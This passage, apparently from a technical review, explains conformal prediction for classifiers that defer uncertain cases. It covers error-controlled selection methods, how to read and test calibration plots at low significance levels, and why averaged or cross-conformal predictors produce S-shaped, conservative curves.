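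On the chemical data, no significance level ε gave a single label to more than about 40% of the cases, so the user had to defer at least about 60%. A case gets a single label only when ε lies between its two p-values. If these intervals are narrow, or lie in different places for different cases, no value of ε falls inside most of them. The limit depends on the predictor as well as the data. With two classes, a shared calibration set and a score of one minus the model's probability, some ε near the model's own error rate gives almost every case a single label.

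The chemical curve also had two error rates for some rejection rates, because a low and a high ε can produce the same number of single sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise using the lower ε in that case. On the spam data, the classifier could reach very low error rates, but perhaps only by rejecting more cases than a user could accept.

These curves plot the formula's estimates rather than counted errors, so they illustrate the formula without testing it. The estimates became noisy at high ε, where empty sets were common and few predictions remained. *Coverage vs Acceptance-Error Curves for Conformal Classification Models* (Smirnov, 2023) uses the similar term "acceptance error" for a different quantity, the average share of false labels that remain in the prediction sets.

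### Ranking a batch by confidence

A user can also start from the number of cases that people have time to review and work back to the error rate. This requires a score for each case that doesn't depend on ε, and conformal prediction offers two. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, so it is high when every label except the best one fits the case badly. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is low when even the best label fits badly. The tissue sample in the first worked example had p-values of 0.60 for "benign" and 0.10 for "malignant", so its confidence is 0.90 and its credibility is 0.60.

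Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, use confidence to rank a whole batch of test cases:

1. Give each of the n cases the label with the largest p-value.
2. Sort the cases by confidence.
3. Keep the m most confident and defer the rest.
4. Estimate the accepted error rate as n(1 − λ)/m, where λ is the lowest confidence among the cases kept.

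The estimate follows from the ordinary guarantee at ε = 1 − λ. With two classes, a kept label is wrong only if the true label has the smaller p-value, and that p-value is then at most 1 − λ. On average, this happens in at most n(1 − λ) cases in the batch. The procedure does not use credibility, so a case that fits neither class can still get a label if one class fits much worse than the other.

Johansson and colleagues compared the estimates with actual errors on ten two-class datasets. They used decision trees and random forests, 100 random splits of each dataset, and rejection rates from 10% to 90%. Estimated and actual accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points on average for both kinds of model. Estimates based on the models' own probabilities were less accurate.

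That close agreement is between averages over 100 splits, so it shows that the estimate has little bias but is weaker evidence of its accuracy on any one batch. The smallest dataset has about 130 test cases per split. After 90% rejection, only about 13 remain, and a single error changes their error rate by nearly eight percentage points.

In the same experiments, the gains from deferral were uneven. On one set of credit applications, deferring half the cases reduced a random forest's error rate from 13.1% to 5.0%, but deferring 90% reduced it only to 4.5%. On a harder credit dataset, the error rate kept falling, from 33.8% with no deferral to 24.8% with half the cases deferred and 12.5% with 90% deferred.

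Johansson and colleagues also estimated precision, the share of accepted positive labels that are correct, by calibrating only on cases that the model labelled positive. These estimates were off by 0.9 percentage points on average for decision trees and 1.4 for random forests. For a hospital that acts on positive results, precision is more useful than overall accuracy.

### Methods that limit the accepted error rate directly

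An error estimate for a level chosen in advance may not hold when a user tries many levels until the estimate drops below a limit, because the test cases then influence the choice. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, prove that one method of making this choice, InfoSP, limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of wrong sets among those reported. When every reported set has one label, this is also the false discovery rate of the labels.

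For two classes, InfoSP takes the smaller p-value of each test case and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for running many statistical tests at once. Given a limit r, the procedure sorts these p-values in ascending order and finds the largest m for which the m-th p-value is at most r × m/n. It reports labels for the m cases with the smallest p-values and defers the others. Because the smaller p-value is one minus the confidence, the procedure keeps as many cases as possible while the estimate n(1 − λ)/m stays at or below r. The proof therefore covers almost the same search that a user of the confidence ranking would want to make.

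In the 1,000-case example, a user who wants at most 5% errors among accepted labels can't use ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.01, because the estimated error rates are 12.5% and 6.7%. If 110 single sets remained at ε = 0.005, the estimate would be 4.5% and the rule would accept at least those 110 cases.

InfoSP requires a batch of test cases exchangeable with the calibration cases. Gazin and colleagues also prove a version, using class-conditional p-values, that allows class proportions to differ between calibration and use, provided that the distribution of cases within each class stays the same.

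They tested the methods on photographs of birds, cats and dogs, with 5,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and a 10% limit on the false coverage rate. When they reported every ordinary conformal set that excluded at least one animal, the rate was about one and a half times the limit. InfoSP kept to the limit but reported fewer sets, which was unavoidable because the extra sets had raised the error rate.

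A hospital may care about only one kind of error, such as cancers among the samples it clears. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès developed in 2023, picks out cases with a desired outcome while limiting the false discovery rate. InfoSP can do the same if it uses the p-value for "malignant" instead of the smaller p-value. The guarantee then limits the expected share of malignant samples among those cleared.

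Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, show that ordinary classification with deferral doesn't need prediction sets at all. Their rule accepts the model's top label when its probability exceeds a threshold. For each possible threshold, it estimates the false discovery rate as

((1 + k)/(h + 1)) / (a/n),

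where k is the number of calibration cases above the threshold that the model labels wrongly, h is the number of calibration cases, and a is the number of the n test cases above the threshold. The rule uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is within the limit. With 1,000 calibration cases, five confident mistakes among them, and 150 of 1,000 test cases above the threshold, the estimate is 4.0%. If all the cases are independent draws from one population, the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted stays within the limit, however poor the model's probabilities are.

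The more general form of the method can report sets of several labels. In simulations with ten classes, 500 calibration cases and 500 test cases, its false coverage rate stayed at or below the 5% limit and was close to it in many settings. InfoSP was often more conservative and reported less useful sets.

#### Cases that arrive one at a time

The false coverage rate is an average over batches, and a batch with no accepted cases counts as having no errors. Jin and Ren note that for a batch of one case, this rate is the probability that the case is both accepted and wrong. Any ordinary conformal set already limits that probability, so a guarantee on the false coverage rate adds nothing for single cases.

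Solomon and colleagues offer a version for cases that arrive one by one, with a threshold that depends only on the calibration set. For a finite calibration set, they prove only the weaker limit, on the probability that a case is both accepted and misclassified. A 5% limit would still allow an error rate of 33% among accepted cases if the classifier accepted 15% of cases. They also prove that this version controls the false coverage rate as the training and calibration sets grow, and in their simulations it performed almost the same as the batch version. Guarantees for this setting are easy to get wrong. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that an earlier method did not guarantee coverage among the cases it selected.

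Jin and Ren's method limits the probability of error given that a case has been selected. It swaps the selected case with each calibration case in turn and checks whether the calibration case would have been selected in its place. The calibration cases that pass form a reference set, and the method computes the prediction set from their scores alone. The guarantee requires exchangeable data and a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration cases.

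The correction has a drawback for deferral because it computes the new prediction set after selection. A case selected for its single label may then receive two labels. If the user defers that case, the remaining cases have gone through a second selection that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, likewise build new sets, which may hold several labels, for the accepted cases. One threshold ensures that the classifier accepts at least a chosen share of cases, and another limits the expected loss among those accepted. One version of the method recomputes the thresholds for every new case and assumes only exchangeability. A faster version fixes them once, and its guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets. In both versions, the minimum calibration size applies to the accepted cases alone. With a 1% limit on expected loss,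 a classifier that accepts 15% of cases therefore needs about 660 calibration cases to supply the required 99 accepted ones.

#### Limits on the classifier's true accepted error rate

Another approach accepts only predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and limits the error rate among them. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains why this is harder than limiting errors over all cases. Raising the threshold reduces both the number of accepted errors and the number of accepted cases, so their ratio can go up or down. Standard conformal risk control assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The paper's method instead chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data. Its guarantee comes from the stability of that choice, meaning how little the result depends on any one example.

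A user who calibrates once may prefer an error limit that holds with high probability for that calibration. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) credits Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv with such a bound for deep networks. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the labelled cases are independent, the earlier binomial calculation applies to the accepted cases alone. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence again requires 299 accepted cases if none is wrong, or 473 if one is. A classifier that accepts 15% of cases would need about 2,000 labelled cases to get 299 accepted ones. A user who tries several thresholds needs more, because each attempt is another chance of passing by luck.

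## What a calibration plot shows at its low end

The accepted error rate depends on the real error rate at the chosen ε. Users have to measure that rate by running the classifier on labelled cases not used for training or calibration. A calibration plot shows the measured error rate at every ε. Exchangeability should guarantee validity, but Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, point out that the guarantee also depends on the code being free of errors, so users should still test the classifier.

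### Drawing and reading the plot

With m labelled test cases, drawing the plot takes three steps.

1. Compute the p-value of each test case's true label.
2. For each ε, count the cases whose p-value is at or below ε. These are the errors, the cases whose prediction set lacks the true label.
3. Divide the count by m and plot the result, the observed error rate, against ε.

If 12 of 1,000 test cases have a true-label p-value of 0.01 or less, the curve passes through 1.2% at ε = 0.01. Vovk (2012) explains in *Cross-conformal predictors* that the curve of a valid predictor lies on or below the diagonal, apart from random fluctuations. Someone working at ε = 0.1 or less can read the main shapes as follows.

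| Shape of the curve | Real error rate at ε ≤ 0.1 | Consequence at these levels |
|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | Equal to ε | The user gets the error rate they asked for |
| Below the diagonal throughout | Lower than ε | Safe, but people receive more cases than necessary |
| Above the diagonal throughout | Higher than ε | Unsafe |
| S-shaped (below at low ε, above at high ε) | Lower than ε | Safe, because the invalid part lies at levels nobody uses |
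| Reversed S (above at low ε, below at high ε) | Higher than ε | Unsafe, even if the predictor is conservative elsewhere |

The S shape is typical of averaged predictors. Linusson and colleagues tried four other ways of combining p-values. Taking the median or applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction also gave conservative results at low ε. An extended chi-square function, based on Fisher's method, and the simple normal form were unsafe there because their error rates exceeded ε.

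A user whose curve lies well below the diagonal may want to raise ε. This is reasonable if, for example, the observed error rate is 2% at ε = 0.05 and the user can tolerate 5%. But the user would be choosing the new level from its results on these test cases, so it needs checking on fresh ones.

Some authors, including Bellotti and Zhao, plot coverage against the confidence level, 1 − ε. The safe side is then above the diagonal, and low significance levels are in the top right corner.

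### Making the low levels visible

A calibration plot normally runs from 0 to 1 on both axes. If the plot is 10 centimetres wide, the levels up to 0.1 take up the first centimetre. An error rate of 2% at ε = 0.01 is twice what the user asked for, but it lies only a millimetre above the diagonal. An error rate of 80% at ε = 0.7 lies a centimetre above the diagonal and is much easier to notice, although it affects no decision.

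In *A novel Deep Learning approach for one-step Conformal Prediction approximation*, Meister, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to output p-values directly. They plotted calibration curves for five of their seven classification tasks over the full range of significance levels and described the curves as approximately following the diagonal. But at ε = 0.1, the networks' average error rates on those five tasks were between about 12% and 20%.

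The simplest remedy is to enlarge the low end. Vovk calls the lower left corner the most important part of the plot in applications and draws it separately, for levels from 0 to 0.2. Even this is coarse for a user working at ε = 0.01, and logarithmic axes are better. With logarithmic axes, an error rate of twice ε lies the same distance above the diagonal at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 0.1. They cannot show an error rate of zero, which is common at the lowest levels, so the plot should also give the number of errors at a few levels. Readers can also see from a label such as "3 errors in 1,000" how little evidence there is at that level.

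Each class needs its own curve. If 1% of samples are malignant, a classifier that excludes the true label for every malignant sample and for no benign one has an overall error rate of 1%, so its overall curve would touch the diagonal at ε = 0.01. Vovk drew separate curves for genuine email and spam because a user of a spam filter first wants to limit how much genuine email it discards.

### How many errors to expect by chance

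If the classifier's true error rate is exactly ε, the number of errors in m independent test cases follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability ε. For 1,000 test cases, this gives the following ranges.

| ε | Expected errors | Range in at least 95% of test sets | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4 to 17 | 0.4% to 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 37 to 64 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
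| 0.10 | 100 | 82 to 119 | 8.2% to 11.9% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 469 to 531 | 46.9% to 53.1% |

These ranges form a binomial band around the diagonal. The band is widest in percentage points in the middle of the plot, but it is widest relative to ε at the low end, where the observed rate can easily be half or one and a half times the true one. A point inside the band doesn't prove that the classifier is valid. For example, ten errors in 1,000 cases give an observed rate of 1%, but they are compatible with any true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

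A test with no errors at all also leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in m cases is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

3/m,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand error-free cases therefore show only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases, or about 4,700 cases with a single error. In the prostate study, one error in 794 biopsies at ε = 0.001 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%.

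Even a good classifier may fail such a strict test. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. These numbers again apply to each class separately.

The binomial band is calculated for a fixed calibrated classifier, which is right for a user evaluating that one classifier. Someone checking whether the software works as the theory predicts must also allow for variation between calibration sets. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* shows that, with this variation included, the number of errors follows a beta-binomial distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases, the range at ε = 0.01 widens from 4–17 errors to 3–20.

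Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking software by repeating the whole procedure on at least 100 random splits of the data and comparing the average coverage with 1 − ε. Vovk did this for a spam filter. At ε = 0.01, the error rate on genuine email averaged 0.999% over 100 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. One split had no errors and another had an error rate of 1.16%. The average is strong evidence that the procedure works on such data, but a user has only one calibrated filter, whose error rate could differ noticeably from 1%.

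### Why neighbouring points are not separate checks

The observed error rate is cumulative, because every case that is an error at ε = 0.01 is also an error at every higher level. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, formally express the observed error rate at ε as the share of true-label p-values at or below ε. The points on a curve that stays close to the diagonal from 0.01 to 0.10 are therefore not separate successful tests.

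Suppose that 1,000 test cases produce 18 errors at ε = 0.01 instead of the expected 10. If the next two steps of 0.01 each add exactly the expected 10 errors, the totals are 28 at ε = 0.02 and 38 at ε = 0.03. All three points lie above the diagonal, but all three contain the same eight surplus errors. For an exactly valid predictor, the correlation between the observed error rates at two levels a < b is

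√(a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))).

The correlation between the observed error rates at two significance levels is 0.70 for the levels 0.01 and 0.02, and 0.91 for 0.05 and 0.06. The test cases also share one calibration set, so a cut-off that happens to be too low raises the error rate for all of them, and adding test cases doesn't correct this.

A binomial band holds for one level at a time. Over many levels, the curve of a valid predictor will often leave the band somewhere by chance. Song and colleagues construct an upper band that holds at every level at once. Under exchangeability, the joint distribution of the true-label p-values is known, so they can simulate it:

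1. Simulate the curve of a valid predictor many times, with the same numbers of calibration and test cases.
2. For each simulated curve, find the largest value of (error rate − ε)/√(ε(1 − ε)).
3. Take a high percentile of these values, such as the 95th, and call it T.
4. Draw the band at ε + T√(ε(1 − ε)).

Because of the square root, the band's margin above the diagonal at ε = 0.01 is a fifth of its margin at ε = 0.5. Song and colleagues compared this band with constant-margin bands, using 100 calibration and 100 test cases, and found the constant-margin bands needlessly loose for levels from 0 to 0.2. They also found it better to leave levels below 0.01 and above 0.99 out of step 2, because large fluctuations there push the whole band up.

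### Measures that reduce the plot to one number

Papers often summarise a calibration plot by its distance from the diagonal. Three measures are common:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal. It tests whether the true-label p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The deviation from validity is the square root of the summed squared gaps at a chosen list of levels. Gauraha and Spjuth (2018), in *conformalClassification*, include it in their software package.
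- Summed miscalibration, which Meister and colleagues report, adds up the absolute gaps.

All three measures are the same whether a gap is below or above the diagonal. For example, over the ten significance levels 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.10, a predictor that makes no errors and one with twice the promised error rate at each level both have a summed miscalibration of 0.55. Both also have a deviation from validity of about 0.20.

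The measures also give a gap at ε = 0.7 the same weight as one at ε = 0.01. Suppose one predictor has an error rate of 3% at ε = 0.01 and is exactly valid at the other levels on the list, so its deviation from validity is 0.02. A second predictor has an error rate of 80% at ε = 0.7 and is exactly valid at the other levels, so its deviation is 0.10. The second looks five times worse, although only the first would harm a user.

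Gauraha and Spjuth credit the deviation measure to *Comparing Performance of Different Inductive and Transductive Conformal Predictors* (Carlsson, Bendtsen and Ahlberg, 2017). That study compared several conformal methods on drug discovery and spam data and found that full conformal prediction had the best validity. If a ranking is based on distance from the diagonal, a method may rank lower simply because it was conservative.

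#### Safe predictors that fail and unsafe ones that pass

With 1,000 test cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level rejects a predictor if the largest gap exceeds about 4.3 percentage points. A predictor with an observed error rate of 5% at ε = 0.10 fails, although it makes half the errors the user accepted. A predictor with a true error rate of 4% at ε = 0.01, and small gaps elsewhere, will usually pass. It makes about 40 errors where the user expected 10. A one-sided test ignores gaps below the diagonal, but its margin is still about 3.9 points, so the second predictor usually passes it too.

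Meister and colleagues' results contain real examples of both problems. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, their networks had average error rates of 2.6%, 5.3% and 13.6% at ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, all on the safe side. Every network failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. On a two-class version of another digit dataset, from the US postal service, summed miscalibration favoured the unsafe predictor:

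| Predictor | Summed miscalibration (lower is better) | Error rate at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with direct p-values | 0.90 | 12.15% |
| Averaged predictor with five models | 3.44 | 1.28% |

However, a predictor can have a low error rate without being useful. On a dataset of red and white wines, the averaged predictor with five models made no errors at ε = 0.10, but only because every prediction set contained both labels.

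The standard critical values of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assume independent, exactly uniform p-values, as *scikit-covtest* (2026), a paper on statistical software, notes. True-label p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. If the calibration and test sets are the same size, a correctly built inductive predictor will fail the nominal 5% test about 31% of the time. The same paper describes an Anderson–Darling test, which is more sensitive to the ends of the distribution. This helps at low ε, but the test still penalises conservative predictors and is also sensitive to gaps near ε = 1.

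*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) suggests using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare groups when a whole range of significance levels matters. The test is sensible for that purpose, but a user who defers cases at ε = 0.01 only needs to know whether the error rate at that level is too high.

### A one-sided test at the chosen level

A binomial test answers that question directly:

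1. Choose ε before looking at the test results.
2. Count the errors x among the m test cases at that level.
3. To look for evidence of danger, calculate the probability of x or more errors if the true rate were ε. If it is 5% or less, conclude that the true rate is above ε.
4. To look for evidence of safety, calculate the probability of x or fewer errors if the true rate were ε. If it is 5% or less, conclude that the true rate is below ε.

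For 1,000 test cases, the limits are:

| ε | Evidence that the rate is below ε | Evidence that the rate is above ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Impossible with 1,000 cases | 4 errors or more |
| 0.01 | 4 errors or fewer | 16 errors or more |
| 0.05 | 38 errors or fewer | 63 errors or more |
| 0.10 | 84 errors or fewer | 117 errors or more |

Between the two limits, the test is inconclusive. A classifier may be unsafe even when the test finds no evidence of danger. For example, at ε = 0.01, a classifier with a true error rate of 1.5% has a 57% chance of making fewer than 16 errors.

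In a high-stakes setting, evidence of safety is the better standard. An exactly valid classifier will rarely meet it at its own ε, because its true error rate equals ε. A hospital that can tolerate a 1% error rate could instead run the classifier at ε = 0.005 and test whether its error rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the classifier has a 44% chance of passing with 1,000 test cases and a 92% chance with 3,000.

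A user who tests several levels or classes can divide the 5% by the number of tests to correct for the extra chances of passing by luck. With two classes, each test would then use 2.5%.

### Reliability diagrams

"Calibration plot" is also a name for a different graph, the reliability diagram, which checks the probabilities that a model attaches to individual predictions. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* lists both names among its keywords. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a weather service that forecasts a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days. If it rained on 38 of them (76%), the forecasts would be about right, but if it rained on only 20 (40%), they would be unreliable.

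A reliability diagram groups predictions with similar probabilities into bins and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin. Wider bins reduce random noise but hide detail. A conformal calibration plot needs no bins because every point on it uses all the test cases.

A good result on one graph doesn't imply a good result on the other. Conformal prediction leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so an overconfident model can have a poor reliability diagram while the error rate of its prediction sets lies on the diagonal of a calibration plot. One advantage of the reliability diagram for deferral is that it shows how often the model is wrong among the predictions it rates at, say, 98% or more, which are the ones a user would be most likely to accept.

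### Errors the plot cannot show

A calibration plot gives no information about accepted cases, because it doesn't show the size of the prediction sets. Suppose a predictor returns the empty set with probability ε and the set of all labels otherwise, regardless of the input. It is exactly valid and its curve follows the diagonal, but it never returns a set with exactly one label. A user therefore also needs the number of single-label sets at the chosen ε and the number of errors among them.

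Separate curves for each group can reveal high error rates only in groups the user thought to check. If the test data don't record who belongs to which group, no plot can show that most of the errors are in one group.

The plot also describes only data like the test data. Researchers often shuffle one dataset and split it at random, which makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable by design. A good curve then shows that the software works, but it is no evidence about next year's patients. Vovk shuffled the postal digits because the original division into training and test sets violates exchangeability. The resulting curves lie close to the diagonal, but they don't show what the error rate would be on the original test set.

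## Why averaging several conformal predictors makes them conservative at low levels

Averaging the p-values of several conformal predictors pulls them toward the middle, so very small p-values become rare. This makes errors at low ε rare too, which gives the calibration plot its S shape. The size of the effect depends on how much the predictors disagree. It is common in experiments, but no theorem guarantees it, and some kinds of disagreement push the error rate above ε even at low levels.

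### Cross-conformal and aggregated predictors

In the inductive procedure, a labelled example either trains the model or calibrates it, never both. The result also depends on a single random split, so a borderline case may get one label after one split and two labels after another. Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk proposed in 2012, uses every example for both purposes:

1. Divide the n labelled examples into K equal parts, or folds. Five or ten are usual.
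2. For each fold, train a model on the other folds and use it to score the examples in the fold.
3. Score the new case with each of the K models, trying each possible label. For each label, count the examples in each fold whose scores are at least as large as the new case's score under the same model.
4. Add up the K counts, add 1 for the new case, and divide by n + 1.

The result is nearly the mean p̄ of the K separate p-values. Vovk gives the exact relation:

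p = p̄ − (K − 1)(1 − p̄)/(n + 1).

The second term is small but matters at low levels. With 1,000 examples in ten folds, each separate p-value is at least 1/101, so their plain average cannot fall below about 0.0099. The cross-conformal p-value can fall to 1/1,001. At ε = 0.005, a predictor using the plain average would therefore keep every label, while the cross-conformal predictor can still exclude some.

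In *Aggregated Conformal Prediction* (2014), Carlsson, Eklund and Norinder generalised the idea. Their aggregated predictor repeats the inductive procedure on many random splits and takes the plain mean of the p-values. They calculate that, with plenty of data, averaging cuts the variance of a borderline decision to a third.

Vovk confirmed the gain in stability on eight random splits of a spam dataset. The average confidence had a standard deviation across splits of 0.109 percentage points for the inductive predictor and 0.048 for a ten-fold cross-conformal one. Averaging also helps organisations that can't share data. In *Aggregating Predictions on Multiple Non-disclosed Datasets using Conformal Prediction*, Spjuth, Carlsson and Gauraha (2018) had each data source run its own predictor and pass on only the predictions. The combined predictor had a lower variance and was conservatively valid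 on the datasets they tried.

### Where the S shape comes from

Suppose two exactly valid predictors give the true label the p-values p₁ and p₂, and that these are independent. Each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the pair is a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The averaged predictor makes an error when (p₁ + p₂)/2 ≤ ε, which means p₁ + p₂ ≤ 2ε. For ε up to 0.5, the points that satisfy this condition form a right triangle in the corner of the square, with two sides of length 2ε. The error probability is the triangle's area:

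P(error) = (2ε)²/2 = 2ε².

A nominal error rate of 5% becomes 0.5%. Above ε = 0.5, the probability of no error is easier to calculate. It is the area of the triangle in the opposite corner, 2(1 − ε)². At ε = 0.8 this is 8%, so the error rate is 92%. The curve crosses the diagonal at ε = 0.5.

With K independent predictors, the triangle becomes a corner of a K-dimensional cube, and for ε up to 1/K the error probability is

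P(error) = (Kε)^K / K!.

Statisticians call the distribution of such a mean the Bates distribution. The more predictors it averages, the more closely the values cluster around 0.5 and the steeper the S becomes:

| ε | One predictor | Mean of two | Mean of five | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.0008% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 2% | 0.03% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
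| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 92% | 99.2% | 99.97% |

Real predictors are not independent, because they are applied to the same case and usually share training data. If they all give the same p-value, the mean equals that p-value and the curve stays on the diagonal. Most averaged predictors fall between independence and full agreement. For example, if two predictors gave identical p-values on a random half of the cases and independent ones on the other half, the error rate at ε = 0.05 would be 2.75%.

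If the averaged predictor's S-shaped calibration curve lies below the diagonal at low levels, it must rise above it somewhere else, because the area under both is 0.5. The area under a calibration curve is one minus the average p-value of the true label. This average is 0.5 for an exactly valid predictor, and averaging the p-values of several such predictors keeps it at 0.5, however the predictors depend on one another.

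### When the low end is not conservative

The area argument also allows the curve to rise above the diagonal at low levels. Suppose two predictors agree on which tenth of the cases is hardest but order the cases within that tenth independently. For those cases, both p-values lie between 0 and 0.1, so the whole S is compressed into this range. The error rate is 0.8% at ε = 0.02 and exactly 5% at ε = 0.05, but 9.2% at ε = 0.08. Such agreement is plausible because different models often perform poorly on the same blurred or mislabelled images.

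In the worst case, averaging doubles the error rate. Suppose ε = 0.05, and the second predictor gives p₂ = 0.10 − p₁ when p₁ is at most 0.10 and p₂ = p₁ otherwise. Both predictors are exactly valid, but in 10% of cases the mean is 0.05, which is low enough to exclude the true label, so the error rate is 10%.

However the p-values depend on one another, the probability that their mean is at most ε is no more than 2ε if each is valid. We can prove this by assigning each p-value p the number 2 − p/ε, or zero if that is negative. If the mean of the p-values is at most ε, the mean of these numbers is at least 1. Each number has an expected value of at most 2ε, so their mean does too. Since that mean is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 1 with probability at most 2ε.

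The bound for cross-conformal predictors is slightly weaker, because their p-values are a little smaller than the mean. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that with K equal folds the error probability is at most

2ε + 2(1 − ε) × (1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1).

With 1,000 examples and ten folds, this bound is 11.7% at ε = 0.05 and 3.8% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the extra term contributes almost as much as the doubled ε. A second bound in the book is tighter when there are many folds, and equals 2ε with one example per fold.

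The book attributes the factor of two to inconsistent rankings. A single model puts all examples in one order, so among ten examples at most four can fit worse than six or more of the others. Cross-conformal prediction uses different models for different comparisons, so example A may fit worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. With enough such cycles, seven examples out of ten can each fit worse than six others, and an intended error rate of 40% becomes 70%. The book says that in practice the error rate of cross-conformal predictors generally doesn't exceed ε.

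These bounds apply to the error rate averaged over many possible datasets. For a user's own dataset, the book proves a much looser limit. With 10,000 examples, ten folds and ε = 0.01, the true error rate is only guaranteed to be below 12.3%, with 95% confidence. The binomial calculation gives a limit of 1.6% for a single inductive predictor with 1,000 calibration cases. A user who needs a proven limit at a low significance level is therefore better off with one inductive predictor.

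### How researchers found the pattern

When Vovk introduced cross-conformal predictors, their validity was an open problem. The calibration plots on the spam data lay close to the diagonal, including in the enlarged lower left corner. Two years later, Carlsson and colleagues stated as a proposition that aggregated predictors are conservatively valid. In their proof, they conclude that the average must be conservatively valid because each component predictor is.

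That conclusion doesn't follow, since averaging the two independent predictors gives a 92% error rate at ε = 0.8. By the area argument, an average of exactly valid predictors can be conservative at every level only if it is exactly valid at every level. Unsmoothed p-values are slightly too large on average, so their average can be slightly conservative at some levels without its error rate exceeding ε at others. This slack shrinks as the calibration set grows.

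Their experiments could not have revealed the problem. Carlsson and colleagues averaged 100 predictors on two sets of drug data with 230 and 198 compounds, where the output was a range of values rather than a set of labels. They tested ε from 0.1 to 0.4, which is the safe half of the S. With support vector machines on the larger dataset, the results were:

| ε | Error rate, single predictor | Error rate, mean of 100 |
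|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.3 | 31.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 22.8% |

In 2017, Linusson and colleagues compared two cross-conformal predictors over the full range of significance levels. The one built from ten support vector machines had a curve near the diagonal, while the one built from ten random forests of only five decision trees each had a clear S-shaped curve. Each component predictor gave evenly spread p-values by itself, so the S shape did not come from the components.

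The results differed because the components agreed to different degrees. A support vector machine is stable, meaning that a small change in its training data barely alters its predictions, so all ten machines ranked the test cases in much the same way. A forest of five trees is unstable, so each fold produced a noticeably different model, and the p-values for the same case were only loosely correlated. Linusson and colleagues conclude that averaged predictors are approximately valid when the underlying learning method is stable. The 2014 paper had already set a similar condition for its random splits, that results from resampled data approach those from the full data as both grow.

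Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019) adopt this explanation in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* and describe the distribution of cross-conformal p-values as lying between the uniform and the Bates distributions. The explanation accounts for the usual pattern but doesn't prove that it must occur, since predictors that agree only on which cases are the hardest tenth also have loosely correlated p-values within that tenth.

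#### Means, medians and products

In the comparison by Linusson and colleagues, taking the median of the p-values was less conservative at low ε than taking their mean. This is consistent with the calculated error rates for five independent predictors at ε = 0.05, which are 0.12% for the median and 0.0008% for the mean. The median's worst-case error rate is also at most 2ε, because the median is at most ε only when at least half of the p-values are, and on average no more than a fraction ε of them are.

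Fisher's method in effect multiplies the p-values, assuming they are independent. If they are not, it counts the same evidence repeatedly. With two identical p-values, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 9.3%, and with ten, a nominal 1% becomes about 15%. Agreement between predictors can therefore make Fisher's method invalid, though it does not harm the mean. This is why Linusson and colleagues found a method based on Fisher's invalid at low ε. Vovk had seen the same failure on the spam data.

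Fisher's method can still be useful for ranking cases, which doesn't require a correct error rate. *Combination of conformal predictors for classification* (2017) reports that it can be advantageous for ranking chemical compounds by the strength of the evidence that they are active.

### A network trained to produce p-values

Averaging ten models also takes about ten times as much training as using one. To avoid this, Meister and colleagues trained networks to output p-values directly. The training objective pushed the p-values of wrong labels toward zero and pushed those of true labels toward a uniform distribution, mainly by matching its mean (0.5) and variance (1/12). These networks trained up to 86% faster than an average of ten models.

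The idea is now mainly of historical interest, because it gives up the rank argument that makes conformal prediction valid. An even spread of p-values on the training data guarantees nothing about new cases. The experiments remain useful for their results on averaged predictors, which served as the comparison. On the easiest of the seven tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones, the error rates were:

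| Predictor | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with direct p-values | 2.6% | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| Single inductive predictor | 3.6% | 8.3% | 18.4% |
| Mean of five predictors | 4.5% | 9.5% | 20.4% |
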